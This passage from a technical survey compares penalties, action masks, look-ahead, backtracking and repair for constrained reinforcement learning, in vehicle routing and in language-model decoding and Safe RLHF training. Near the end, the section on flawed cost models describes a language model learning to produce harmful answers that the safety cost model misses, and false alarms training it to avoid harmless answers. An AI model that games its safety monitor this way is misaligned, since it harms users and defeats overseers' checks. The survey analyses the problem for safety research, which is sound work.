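Their alternative is to learn the mask from attempts. They assume that an action is valid if its score is positive, that the score is a weighted sum of d known features, and that each attempt reveals the score's exact value. Each attempt therefore gives one equation for the d unknown weights. An agent that avoids actions it could already have ruled out makes at most d invalid attempts in all of training, so at most 16 if there are 16 features.

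The bound requires an exact score from each attempt, which a yes-or-no check doesn't provide. Reboul and colleagues tested their algorithms on random problems with 10 states and 5 actions. Their criticism of penalties is persuasive for fixed rules, but they did not test it by including a penalised agent in the experiments.

### What happens when the penalty comes later

None of these studies tests a penalty given at the end of an episode. The environment detects each invalid action immediately, so the agent receives any penalty in the same step and has no credit assignment problem. An invalid action also usually leaves the state unchanged, so the agent can try again. By contrast, a courier who goes to A first can't undo the move and learns of the lateness two moves later.

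The masks in these experiments were easy to compute because they only required checking the current state, not searching for a feasible completion. The results therefore don't establish that masks would outperform penalties by even more if the penalties were delayed, though that may be true for exact masks.

A simple mask can enforce some limits on totals. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) studies several agents that share tasks under a fixed energy allowance for the whole episode. The mask blocks any action that could use more energy than remains. With an allowance of 10 units and actions that use 3 units each, it permits three actions and blocks the fourth. Because using no energy is always an option, the mask keeps every episode within the limit under any trained policy, while a multiplier controls only the average violation. The paper proves this guarantee but does not measure how a delayed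 penalty would compare.

Valid action suppression could well occur with delayed penalties too. It only requires that an action be worse than the alternatives in the states the agent visits, and an action can be worse because it leads to a penalty 40 steps later. In the earlier server example, an agent that often exceeds the latency limit after a second slow placement might learn to avoid slow servers even for the first placement, where they are acceptable. The updates would be noisier than in Craftax, so the size of the effect is hard to predict.

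The same server problem would make a good test. An experimenter could train one agent with a penalty for excess latency applied after the last placement, a second with the same penalty applied as soon as the excess becomes unavoidable, and a third with a mask. Comparing the first two would measure how much the delay harms performance, and comparing the last two would measure what the mask adds beyond removing the delay.

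## Approximating a mask when the exact one is too expensive

An exact mask allows only actions after which the episode can still be completed without violating a constraint. Computing one takes almost no work for the latency limit in the server example, but it usually takes too much computation for delivery routes with deadlines, so much of the work on approximate masks is about such routes.

### Local masks and look-ahead on the courier's route

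The simplest approximation is a local mask, which checks only whether the next step breaks a rule. At the depot it allows all three stops, because the courier would reach A at time 1, B at time 2 or C at time 3, each within its deadline. If the courier goes to A, the mask then blocks C, because the courier would arrive too late, at time 4. It still allows B, but after B only C remains, so the courier has no permitted move. A courier who starts with B also can't reach C in time. Starting with C is correct, but the mask then allows A, at time 6, which makes the courier late for B.

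A courier who picks at random among the permitted stops completes CBA one time in six, as often as a courier with no mask. The local mask prevents late arrivals here only by leaving the courier stranded.

A one-step look-ahead does better. For each candidate stop, the program works out when the courier would arrive there, and then whether the courier could drive from there straight to each of the other remaining stops in time. If even one of them would be late, it blocks the candidate:

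| Decision | Candidate | Arrival at the others, driving straight there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stop | A at time 1 | B 2, C 4 | Blocked, C late |
| First stop | B at time 2 | A 3, C 4 | Blocked, C late |
| First stop | C at time 3 | B 5, A 6 | Allowed |
| Second stop, after C | A at time 6 | B 7 | Blocked, B late |
| Second stop, after C | B at time 5 | A 6 | Allowed |

Only CBA remains. If driving straight to a stop is the fastest way to reach it, the look-ahead never blocks a stop that could lead to a feasible route, because a courier who can't get there in time directly can't get there in time by a detour either.

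The look-ahead can still miss dead ends because it checks the remaining stops one at a time. Suppose a courier would reach stop X at time 5 with two parcels left, both due by time 8, for customers who live 2 units away in opposite directions. The courier could reach either customer at time 7, so the look-ahead allows X, but the other parcel would then arrive at time 11. A two-step look-ahead would detect this. It would still miss a case where the courier can serve any two of three remaining customers on time, but not all three.

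### Why the exact mask is NP-hard

Suppose every stop has the same deadline, T. An exact mask allows the courier to start with A exactly when some route that starts with A visits all the other stops by time T. The mask therefore allows at least one first stop exactly when a route of length T or less exists. Deciding whether such a route exists is the yes-or-no version of the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard, so a fast method for computing exact masks would also solve that problem quickly.

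Looking further ahead also quickly increases the computation required. With 100 stops to visit, a one-step look-ahead checks 9,900 ordered pairs of stops before the first move, and a two-step look-ahead checks about 970,000 ordered triples.

*Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) points out that the difficulty is less serious with several vehicles. If one vehicle can no longer reach a customer in time, another can leave the depot at time 0 and go there instead. The problem is hard when a single vehicle has to make every visit.

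### Proactive Infeasibility Prevention

Bi and colleagues' method, Proactive Infeasibility Prevention, combines a penalty with a one-step look-ahead. They tested it mainly on routes with time windows, where each stop has an opening time and a deadline, and a vehicle that arrives early has to wait.

They treat the task as a CMDP with a threshold of 0, since no lateness is acceptable. The training score is

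−(route length + λ × total lateness + number of late stops)

This is the Lagrangian with one extra term, the count of late stops. They fix the multiplier λ at 1 because they found it inefficient to adjust during training. They also report that a larger λ made infeasible routes rarer but longer routes more common. The extra term is useful because a penalty proportional to lateness is close to zero when a vehicle is only slightly late. Their maps are 1 unit wide, so with the extra term each late stop is penalized at least as much as driving across the whole map.

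The look-ahead mask then blocks stops as in the courier example. It takes much more computing time than a local mask, so Bi and colleagues also developed a version in which the routing network learns to predict the mask. A second output of the network estimates the probability that the look-ahead would block each unvisited stop. During most of training, these predictions replace the calculation. For problems with 100 stops, the program computes the true mask in only a few hundred of the 10,000 training rounds: at the start, at the end and for 20 rounds in every 1,000 in between. This made training 5.8 times faster.

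Predicting the mask is harder than it sounds because the examples can be very unbalanced. In the hardest problems, the look-ahead blocked up to 20 stops for each one it allowed. A network that always predicts "blocked" is then right 95% of the time and useless as a mask. Bi and colleagues therefore weight the examples:

weight of a blocked stop = N / (2 × number blocked)

weight of an allowed stop = N / (2 × number allowed)

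where N is the total number of stops checked. With 20 blocked and one allowed, the weights are 0.525 and 10.5, so both groups count equally. Without this correction, the network got every example of the rarer kind wrong on several sets of problems, and the solver found no feasible routes.

### How much the look-ahead and the learned mask help

The main tests used POMO, a neural network that builds a route stop by stop. It learns through REINFORCE, with the average score of several routes for the same problem as the baseline. Once trained, it proposes eight routes per problem by rotating and reflecting the map. A problem counts as unsolved if none of the eight is feasible.

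Bi and colleagues made the hard problems by drawing a random route and placing a narrow time window around each of its arrival times, so every problem has at least one solution. These were the results for 10,000 hard problems with 100 stops:

| Training | Look-ahead in use | Unsolved problems | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | None | 100% | 21 seconds |
| Penalty and computed mask | None | 100% | 21 seconds |
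| Penalty and computed mask | One step | 16.27% | 48 seconds |
| Penalty and computed mask | Two steps | 12.88% | 35 minutes |
| Penalty and learned mask | None | 63.29% | 21 seconds |
| Penalty and learned mask | One step | 6.48% | 48 seconds |
| Penalty and learned mask | Two steps | 5.63% | 35 minutes |

The penalty-only solver didn't fail for lack of attempts. With 80 routes per problem instead of eight, it still solved nothing.

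The learned mask saves time during training but does not replace the look-ahead after training. The 6.48% result depends on computing the true one-step mask at every step in deployment, and without it almost two thirds of the problems stay unsolved. This resembles the collapse in Craftax when the agent lost its mask.

Surprisingly, a learned imitation of the mask can give better results than the mask itself. This may be because its errors let the agent make some bad moves during training, so the agent learns from the penalty about deadlines that a correct mask would have hidden. The results without look-ahead fit this explanation, since the agent trained with the learned mask still solved over a third of the problems and the one trained with the computed mask solved none. But on hard problems with 50 stops, the learned mask did worse, leaving 3.07% unsolved compared with 2.67% for the computed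 mask.

A second step of look-ahead is not worth the extra solving time. It reduced the share of unsolved problems from 16.27% to 12.88% but multiplied the solving time by more than 40. Proposing 24 routes per problem with one step of look-ahead reduced the share to 11.75% in only 2.4 minutes.

The difficulty of the problems matters more than any of these choices. With wide time windows, the penalty alone was enough to solve every problem, and with medium ones it left 0.12% of the 100-stop problems unsolved. The look-ahead still shortened the routes, and on the medium problems it reduced the average excess over the best known length from 10.9% to 4.7%.

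A designer who already has an agent trained with a penalty may not have to train a new one from scratch to use a mask. On medium problems with 50 stops, Bi and colleagues trained an agent for 10,000 rounds without the look-ahead mask, then for 100 more with it. The share of unsolved problems fell from 3.77% to 1.03%, close to the 0.90% achieved by using the mask throughout. Training took 61 hours instead of 120, but the routes were 4.6% longer than the best known, compared with 2.9%.

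### LMask: backtracking from dead ends

A look-ahead tries to foresee every dead end. Li and colleagues instead let the agent run into some of them and then go back. Their method, LMask, starts from a mask that may allow too much but never blocks a stop that could lead to a feasible route. It refines this mask only where the agent gets stuck:

1. Compute a cheap mask for the current prefix.
2. If the mask allows at least one stop, choose one with the policy and move on.
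3. If it allows none, undo the last move, block that move in the earlier mask and choose again.
4. If the number of undone moves reaches a set budget, allow every unvisited stop so that the agent can at least finish the route, even if it arrives late.

Of the masks that Li and colleagues use, the one that takes the least computation allows no further stops once any remaining stop can't be reached in time. With this mask, a courier who goes to A first finds that C can't be reached in time, returns to the depot and rules out A as the first stop. The same thing happens if the courier tries B next. After C, the courier may try A, find that B would be late, then go back and choose B instead. Finding the route CBA takes at most three corrections.

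If a feasible route exists and the budget is unlimited, LMask produces only feasible routes and can produce any feasible route. The proof of feasibility relies on the mask for the final stop, which is always exact because no later stops remain to be checked, so the agent can't complete an infeasible route. The guarantee doesn't limit how long the search takes.

During training, Li and colleagues keep the budget small to save time, and they penalise the total lateness of any route that exceeds it. They also tell the network how often the program has corrected the current mask and whether the budget has run out. Without these inputs, the same prefix would look identical before and after a correction. On medium problems with 50 stops, the inputs reduced the average excess length from 2.31% to 1.68%.

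Li and colleagues compared LMask with Bi and colleagues' solvers on hard problems with 100 stops. LMask used a one-step look-ahead as its initial mask. The draft-limit problems in the table concern ships that load cargo at each port and must stay below that port's weight limit:

| | Computed look-ahead | Learned mask in training | LMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time windows: unsolved | 16.68% | 6.60% | 0.00% |
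| Time windows: solving time | 28 seconds | 31 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Draft limits: unsolved | 21.65% | 8.43% | 0.26% |
| Draft limits: excess length | 12.87% | 12.53% | 4.34% |

This is a large improvement. Even when the computed look-ahead solver proposed 30 times as many routes, it left 7.97% of the time-window problems unsolved after almost 13 minutes. On problems with 50 stops and time windows narrower or wider than in training, LMask solved everything, while the learned-mask solver left between 1.8% and 10.4% unsolved. However, part of LMask's speed comes from a faster implementation of the look-ahead rather than from backtracking.

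Backtracking is efficient only if the agent discovers a mistake soon after making it. Suppose the agent makes a wrong choice and the mask then allows four options at each step until the agent reaches an obvious dead end. If the dead end is two steps away, the program undoes at most 4² + 4 + 1 = 21 moves before it corrects the original mistake. If it is five steps away, the program may have to undo as many as 1,365 moves.

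Li and colleagues show both cases on small draft-limit problems with 19 ports. In one, the agent made its mistake at step 14, and a budget of 100 was enough to recover. In the other, the mask allowed only one port at each step that it should have blocked, but the agent chose that port at step 9. A budget of 10,000 was too small to recover, and 11,000 was enough. A good policy is therefore as important as a good mask, especially early in the route. Bi and colleagues found that violations in their solver's routes usually began within the first few stops.

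### Draft limits have a cheap exact mask

Both teams use approximate masks for draft limits, but the exact one is easy to compute. To ensure their test problems are solvable, Li and colleagues use the known result that a feasible order exists if and only if visiting the ports in order of increasing limit is feasible. The same reasoning applies to the ports that remain after any partial route, since only the load so far carries over. An exact mask can therefore check each candidate port by sorting the remaining ports by limit and testing that one order.

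Suppose each of three ports adds 1 unit of cargo, and the limits are 2 at P, 2 at Q and 3 at R. A one-step look-ahead allows the ship to start at R, because it could then go to either P or Q with a load of 2. The exact mask checks the order R, P, Q, finds a load of 3 at Q and blocks R.

With this mask, no draft-limit problem would remain unsolved, and the agent would never need to backtrack. Bi and colleagues' results support the rule, since a simple program that always sailed to the port with the lowest limit found a feasible route for every problem. On the hard 100-port problems, however, its routes were on average about two and a half times as long as the best known. Before approximating a mask, a designer should check whether the constraint has this structure. Time windows lack it because travel times depend on the order of the stops, whereas each port adds the same cargo no matter when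 the ship visits.

### Repairing finished routes

A program can correct mistakes after construction instead of preventing them during it. *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* presents Construct-and-Refine, in which one part of a network builds several routes and another part improves them in 5 to 20 steps. The paper tests two kinds of repair. One cuts a route at up to four places and reconnects the pieces, possibly reversing some of them. The other removes a stop and inserts it elsewhere.

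The kind of repair affects how many steps a route needs. Reversing the courier's route ABC turns it into CBA in one step, while moving one stop at a time takes two. If the route is ACB, moving A to the end gives CBA in one step, but reversing stretches of the route takes two.

These are the results for 10,000 problems with 100 stops and somewhat wider time windows than in the hard tests above:

| Method | Unsolved problems | Solving time |
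|---|---|---|
| One-step look-ahead | 6.96% | 32 seconds |
| One-step look-ahead, ten times as many samples | 4.47% | 4.7 minutes |
| Construct-and-Refine without look-ahead, 20 steps | 2.34% | 2.1 minutes |
| Construct-and-Refine with look-ahead, 5 steps | 0.10% | 58 seconds |
| Construct-and-Refine with look-ahead, 20 steps | 0.02% | 2.4 minutes |
| Repair of random routes, 5,000 steps | 0.02% | 30 minutes |

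Repair works best when the routes are already nearly feasible, so the look-ahead mask remains useful. The solver and the repair network also have to be trained together. On problems with 50 stops, adding a separately trained repair network to the look-ahead solver only reduced the share of unsolved problems from 2.67% to 2.59%, while joint training reduced it to 0.00%.

In joint training, the construction part receives a bonus for varied routes and learns to imitate repaired routes that are better than its own. Both parts also share the layers that process the problem, and this sharing mattered most. When the layers were separate, 2.58% of the problems stayed unsolved even with the imitation.

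A conventional program can also do the repairs. LKH-3, a route optimiser, left 53.11% of Bi and colleagues' hard 100-stop problems unsolved when they limited it to 100 trials per problem. When it started from the routes of their learned-mask solver, it left only 0.21% unsolved in the same time.

The Construct-and-Refine paper doesn't compare its method with LMask. The closest evidence is a test on Bi and colleagues' original hard problems, where Construct-and-Refine left 3.52% unsolved in 2.3 minutes. LMask left none unsolved in 18 seconds on problems about as difficult for the look-ahead solver. But Construct-and-Refine had trained only on wider time windows, and the two teams used different hardware. LMask looks stronger for narrow time windows, though a fair test would train both on the same problems.

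### When a mask makes the routes worse

A mask can give poor results even when it takes little compute. *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* also studies a fleet of vans with limits on load and route length, where customers have time windows and some return goods. A new van can always leave the depot, so checking the next stop is enough to keep every route feasible. This mask blocked more than 60% of the stops.

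An agent that trained with the mask settled quickly on long routes, averaging 27.0 in total length for 100 customers. When it trained with penalties instead, and the program used the mask only to rebuild infeasible results, the average was 24.6, or 9% shorter. The mask removes useful visits that are a little late or a little too heavy, and an agent that never tries them may learn less about how to arrange the rest of the route. In the previous section's experiments, the mask removed orders that accomplished nothing, and it sped up learning without making the final result much worse.

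Construct-and-Refine adds a repair stage before the rebuilding. With 100 customers, 3.1% of the solutions were infeasible after construction and 1.9% after repair. Rebuilding made the rest feasible and increased the length slightly, from 24.2 to 24.4. Designers whose mask is quick to compute therefore have reason to also try training without it and applying it only at the end.

### Matching the method to the task

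Backtracking and repair both require a plan that nobody has started to carry out, since a courier who has already driven to A can't undo the visit. An agent that acts on each decision immediately has to rely on a mask that looks ahead and on what it learned from penalties. If it has a reliable simulator, it can plan the whole episode before acting and use any of these methods.

For plans, the choice between backtracking and repair depends mainly on when a mistake can be detected. Backtracking suits constraints such as deadlines, where a program can recognise a dead end from a partial plan because a stop that can no longer be reached in time will stay unreachable. It helps much less if the only check is a simulation of the finished design, as with the solar plant's salt temperature. Repair suits that case better because it starts from complete solutions. However, the repair network for routes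 also received the size of the violation at each stop, and a yes-or-no check would provide much less information.

Training should include a penalty whichever of these approximations is used. Look-ahead misses some dead ends, backtracking can exhaust its budget, and repair can run out of steps. In each case, the agent does better if it already tends to avoid violations. If the constraints are as loose as those in Bi and colleagues' easy problems, the penalty may be enough by itself.

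None of the methods guarantees a feasible route within a fixed time, but checking a finished route takes only a few additions, so the program can pass any unsolved problems to a slower solver. LKH-3 took 1.4 days to run on all 10,000 hard problems and left 0.07% unsolved. Running it only on the 6.48% that the learned-mask solver failed to solve would add a little over two hours, if those problems took no longer than average.

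## Applying penalties and masks to language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each answer can be treated as an episode. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and the episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025), which models safety as a CMDP, points out that the set of actions is the model's whole vocabulary. The transitions are deterministic because each chosen token is added to the text.

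### What can be checked at each token

A grammar is the easiest requirement to check early. If the output must be valid JSON, a parser can check whether each candidate token leaves some way to complete the output as valid JSON. Blocking the tokens that don't is called grammar-constrained decoding, and it is an exact mask if there is no length limit. Spending limits can also be checked early. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) studies agents with a hard budget and a known price for every tool call, so a mask could block any call that costs more than the agent has left.

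Whether a passage is harmful or inaccurate usually depends on the rest of the answer. A paragraph that describes a scam may go on to explain how to avoid it, and a false statement may be a myth that the next sentence corrects. Some violations become permanent early, since no later sentence can undo a complete set of instructions for making a weapon. But a program can rarely tell from the first few tokens how an answer will continue.

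The same is true of agents that carry out tasks. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) notes that the correct action at each step is usually unknown, so it trains agents on scores that another language model gives to whole episodes.

### How a grammar mask distorts the output

A grammar mask guarantees valid output, but it can change which valid outputs the model produces. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the valid outputs are 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings of 0s and 1s that start with 1. If the model chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability for each digit, all 32 possible strings are equally likely, so each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17 once the invalid ones are excluded.

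With the mask, the model still starts with 0 half the time, and the mask then forces the other four digits to be 0. The string 00000 therefore has probability 1/2, and each of the other 16 strings has probability 1/32.

The distortion arises because the mask rescales the allowed tokens' probabilities to sum to 1 at every step. *AdapTrack* (2025) gives a formula for the effect, which takes the total probability of the allowed tokens before rescaling at each step of a valid output and multiplies these totals. The smaller the product, the more the mask raises that output's probability. For 00000 the product is 1 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, and for 10000 it is 1, so the mask makes 00000 16 times as likely as 10000.

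*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves what the probability of the next token v should be:

p(v | prefix, valid output) = p(v | prefix) × h(prefix followed by v) / h(prefix)

where h is the probability that the model would finish with a valid output if it continued without a mask. In the example, h is 17/32 at the start and 1/16 after a first 0. The model should therefore choose 0 first with probability 1/2 × (1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17. An exact mask uses only the fact that h is above zero, and ignores its size.

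### Correcting the distortion

Computing h exactly generally requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which takes too much computation. A simple alternative is to generate complete outputs without a mask and discard the invalid ones. This gives the right distribution, and in the example it takes about two attempts per valid string. But the number of attempts has no upper limit, as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes.

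Özgü and colleagues instead estimate h with a small model. To train it, they generate 1,000 outputs without a mask, check whether each is valid, and label every token in an output with the result. This labeling is appropriate because h is the probability that a given prefix eventually leads to a valid output. Copying a verdict to every step caused errors in RLSF, where the aim was to find the unsafe step. The small model predicts h from the candidate token and the parser's internal state, and the program uses the prediction to reweight the allowed tokens. The mask still blocks forbidden tokens, so every completed output is valid.

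They tested the method on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. The table shows the average distance from the correct distribution, measured as KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. The distance in the five-digit example is 0.47 with natural logarithms.

| Method | Average distance | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Mask only | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| Online sampling | 0.351 | 16.62 |
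| Mask and small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| Mask and logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| Mask and logistic regression, candidate token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

Online sampling learns from its own failed attempts while it runs. Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 samples per grammar to limit computation, so its poor result applies to a small sampling budget. The learned correction is also less reliable outside these grammars. Logistic regression improved on the mask for three of four database queries but made the distribution worse for the fourth, the only one that combined tables.

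An exact correction is possible for diffusion language models, which predict many positions at once, when a finite automaton (a simple machine with a fixed number of states) can check the constraint. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) proves that its algorithm samples from the correct distribution in this case.

A length limit can also make an output invalid, even when every token was allowed. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that constrained models, especially small ones, sometimes repeat themselves endlessly. If the output then reaches its length limit, it may stop before closing a bracket. An exact mask would also have to check that enough tokens remain to finish.

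These distortions matter most when a designer adds a mask to a model that trained without one. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask on during training and scores complete outputs, so the model can learn to avoid tokens that are valid but lead to poor endings. Training then aims for a high score, so matching the original model's distribution matters less.

### Safe RLHF

No parser can check for harm, so researchers have mostly used penalties. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to get high scores from it. A single preference has to cover both helpfulness and safety, which often conflict. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated the two and treated the problem as a CMDP.

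Crowdworkers marked each answer as harmful or harmless, using 14 categories such as violence and privacy violations. They then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The safety data trained a cost model C, by minimising the following loss for each pair:

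−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂))

Here y₁ is the more harmful answer, s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one, and σ converts a number into a probability. The first term makes the more harmful answer score higher. The other two terms push the scores of harmful answers above 0 and those of harmless answers below it.

The reward and cost models score only complete answers, so the reward and cost are zero until the last token. Training also penalises the language model at every token for moving away from its original behaviour.

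Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0. Because this is hard to guarantee, they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable safety margin. But harmless answers have negative costs, so they can cancel out harmful ones in the average, just as early parcels could cancel out late ones in the courier example.

Researchers put Alpaca-7B, a small model that often gave harmful answers, through three rounds of labelling and training. The training used Proximal Policy Optimization with a learned multiplier. From the second round on, they also added prompts designed to make the latest model misbehave. According to crowdworkers, the share of harmful answers to the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human reviewers also found the final model much more helpful.

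They also tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but still did worse than the learned multiplier when GPT-4 judged them. This is reasonable evidence for adjusting the weight, although they tested nothing between 2 and 5.

### Constrained training after Safe RLHF

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new algorithm on the objective from the 2023 formulation, using a cost model that Dai and colleagues released. Other work has changed how training enforces the limit.

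In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) replace the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the threshold. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a penalty weight of R/ε keeps the best policy's average excess at or below ε. With rewards up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, for example, the weight must be at least 100. In practice, they use a moderate weight instead of calculating one. The guarantee covers only the average cost, as they acknowledge, so individual answers can still be harmful.

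Developers now train many language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to the same prompt. Like Rownak and colleagues' method for the hybrid vehicle, it subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds yes/no costs for whole episodes and sets thresholds on how often violations may occur.

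Girgis and colleagues found that it matters whether a program normalises the reward and the cost before or after adding them. Suppose the reward has a standard deviation of 10 within a group of answers, and one answer in five breaks the constraint, so the cost has a standard deviation of 0.4. If the program gives both a weight of 0.5, adds them and then normalises the sum, the reward has 25 times as much influence as the cost, and this ratio changes from group to group. If the program normalises each one first, their influence is equal. Girgis and colleagues report that normalising each one first made the multipliers more stable and met the limits more reliably in a grid world, a driving benchmark and mathematical reasoning.

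Normalising the cost separately also strengthens the signal from rare violations. If one of 16 answers breaks the constraint, its normalised cost is 3.9, compared with 1 when half of them do. If all 16 break it, the cost still provides no signal. With separate normalisation, the training objective is no longer exactly the Lagrangian, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge.

### An agent with a mask and a penalty

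Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GPAgentBench-2K*, used this method to train an agent that acts as a family doctor. The agent can question a simulated patient, examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer to a specialist. A mask enforces the order of the steps, for example by allowing treatment only after a diagnosis. The costs cover missed referrals, unnecessary referrals and spending on tests. Both trained versions below used the mask:

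| | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 40.4% | 48.5% | 52.2% |
| Missed referrals | 89.6% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| Unnecessary referrals | 21.1% | 28.5% | 26.1% |

The constraints barely reduced missed referrals. Among the 201 test patients who needed a specialist, the two trained versions differed by about three missed referrals. The mask couldn't help because it controls the order of the actions and has no information about which patients need a referral.

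This failure may have come from a lack of good examples to learn from, since the untrained agent missed nine in ten necessary referrals. The penalty may also have been too weak, because Chen and colleagues capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable. An inaccurate cost model can't explain the failure, since the referral labels came from real records that two senior physicians had checked.

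### Tracking a safety budget during generation

Some methods apply the constraint while the model generates text. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and adds the remaining safety budget to the state, as in Sauté RL. The paper's program, InferenceGuard, generates several possible continuations, keeps the best ones and repeats this until the answer is complete.

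A running budget doesn't help when costs arrive only at the end, so Ji and colleagues train a small second network, called a critic, on complete answers. The critic reads the language model's internal state and predicts whether the finished answer will stay within budget. If it predicts that the answer will go over, the continuation gets a large penalty. When a cost model can score partial answers, the method uses those scores directly.

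Alpaca-7B stayed within a budget of 10 in 91.04% of its answers, and the final Safe RLHF model did so in all of its answers. The "almost surely" in the title refers to a theorem about an optimal policy with an infinite penalty, which the program, like Sauté RL, only approximates.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) takes a simpler approach, estimating one multiplier from a small set of examples and using it to score candidate answers. When the program chooses among complete answers, this multiplier corresponds to the solution for a limit on the average cost. When the program chooses token by token, the method is only a heuristic.

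A budget works more naturally if every token has a cost. *The Weakest Link* (2026) trains a model to imitate a stronger "teacher" model's reasoning and suggests using the negative logarithm of the teacher's probability as the cost of each token. A token the teacher gives a 50% probability then uses 0.7 units of the budget, and a token with a 0.1% probability uses 6.9. The paper uses a Sauté-style budget for each episode, on the grounds that multiplier updates are unstable and require too much computation for large language models.

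### When the cost model is wrong

Anyone can calculate the lateness in the courier example, but the cost in Safe RLHF is a neural network's estimate of what people would consider harmful. Errors in this estimate change the constraint.

Dai and colleagues' first cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly, but those in later rounds classified only about 85% correctly. Errors of this size matter more as the language model becomes safer. If a cost model were right 86% of the time for both harmful and harmless answers, and 2.45% of answers were harmful, it would flag about 16% of all answers, and 87% of those would be harmless. Further training would then mostly teach the language model to avoid harmless answers.

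Pandit and colleagues give examples of such false alarms. One prompt asks how a character in a novel could pick a lock, and the answer recommends calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this answer 0.80, which counts as unsafe. It also scored a refusal describing social engineering as dangerous and unethical at 0.70. Pandit and colleagues conclude that the model reacts to keywords more than to meaning.

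They also attribute the false alarms to training on comparisons, which can raise a harmless answer's cost just because another answer is safer. They argue that this gets worse with more answers per prompt, because k answers have k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. However, the loss published by Dai and colleagues includes both answers' labels in every comparison, so the labels' total weight grows as fast as the number of comparisons. This makes the explanation doubtful, although the false alarms are real.

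Pandit and colleagues train their cost model only on harmful/harmless labels, and it agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time. Dai and colleagues had tried a safety classifier as the cost and found it much less effective at reducing harm. The two teams used different data and penalties, so it is unclear which kind of cost model is better.

Missed harm is more dangerous than false alarms because optimisation can push the model towards harm that goes undetected. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes the same problem in planning, where a search favours actions with the best predicted results, including some that look good only because the prediction is wrong.

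Suppose a model writes 20 answers to a dangerous request. Ten are refusals, and ten are harmful answers that the reward model rates as more helpful. The cost model has a 5% chance of missing each harmful answer, independently of the others. If the program picks an accepted answer at random, that answer will be harmful about 5% of the time. If it picks the accepted answer with the highest reward, that answer will be harmful whenever the cost model has missed at least one of the ten, which happens 40% of the time. Training can make this worse, because the language model can learn to produce the kind of answer that the cost model misses.

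*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires training to meet the cost limit with high confidence, but a trained cost model still defines harm, so the guarantee covers only the learned cost. InferenceGuard's success rates also come from a trained cost model, the one from Safe RLHF, so they don't show how many answers a person would consider safe.

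Dai and colleagues reduced the risk by collecting new human labels for the latest model's answers in every round. RLSF and TraCeS similarly request new labels when the policy changes.

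## Testing whether the constraint holds

Even with a correct cost, a penalty only pushes a policy towards its limit, and a mask may be approximate or rest on a wrong model. The designer therefore has to test the finished policy. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Stop training and keep the policy fixed. Run it as it will run in use: with or without its mask, and either sampling its actions or always taking the most probable one.
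2. Before testing, write down the limit, the highest acceptable violation rate and the number of episodes.
3. Draw new problems or starting states from the conditions expected in use.
4. For every episode, record the return, whether it met each constraint and the size of any violation.
5. Calculate an upper bound on the violation rate as well as the observed rate.
6. Repeat the test under disturbances such as sensor noise. If the claim is about the training method, test several policies trained from different random starts.
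7. Test the whole system again with its final check and fallback switched on.

### Keeping reward and violations apart

An agent can avoid every violation by doing nothing, and it can often complete every task by ignoring the limits. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) ran trained policies for 10,000 episodes each. In one task, a simulated car has to reach a goal without its total cost exceeding 100. An agent trained on reward alone completed the task every time but exceeded the limit in 19.5% of episodes. An agent with a learned multiplier exceeded it in 3.7% of episodes but failed the task in 10.1%.

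GS and colleagues also count the episodes that fail for either reason, which gives 19.5% for the first agent and 13.7% for the second. This combined rate is convenient for accepting or rejecting a policy, but the designer needs the separate rates to know what to fix.

### Infeasible attempts and unsolved problems

A program that proposes several solutions to the same problem and keeps the best has two failure rates. One is the share of attempts that are infeasible, and the other is the share of problems left without any feasible solution. Bi and colleagues report both for routes with time windows. These two networks trained with a penalty and no look-ahead:

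| Network and problems | Attempts per problem | Infeasible attempts | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention model, medium, 100 stops | 1,280 | 50.19% | 0.09% |
| POMO, hard, 50 stops | 8 | 39.26% | 35.25% |

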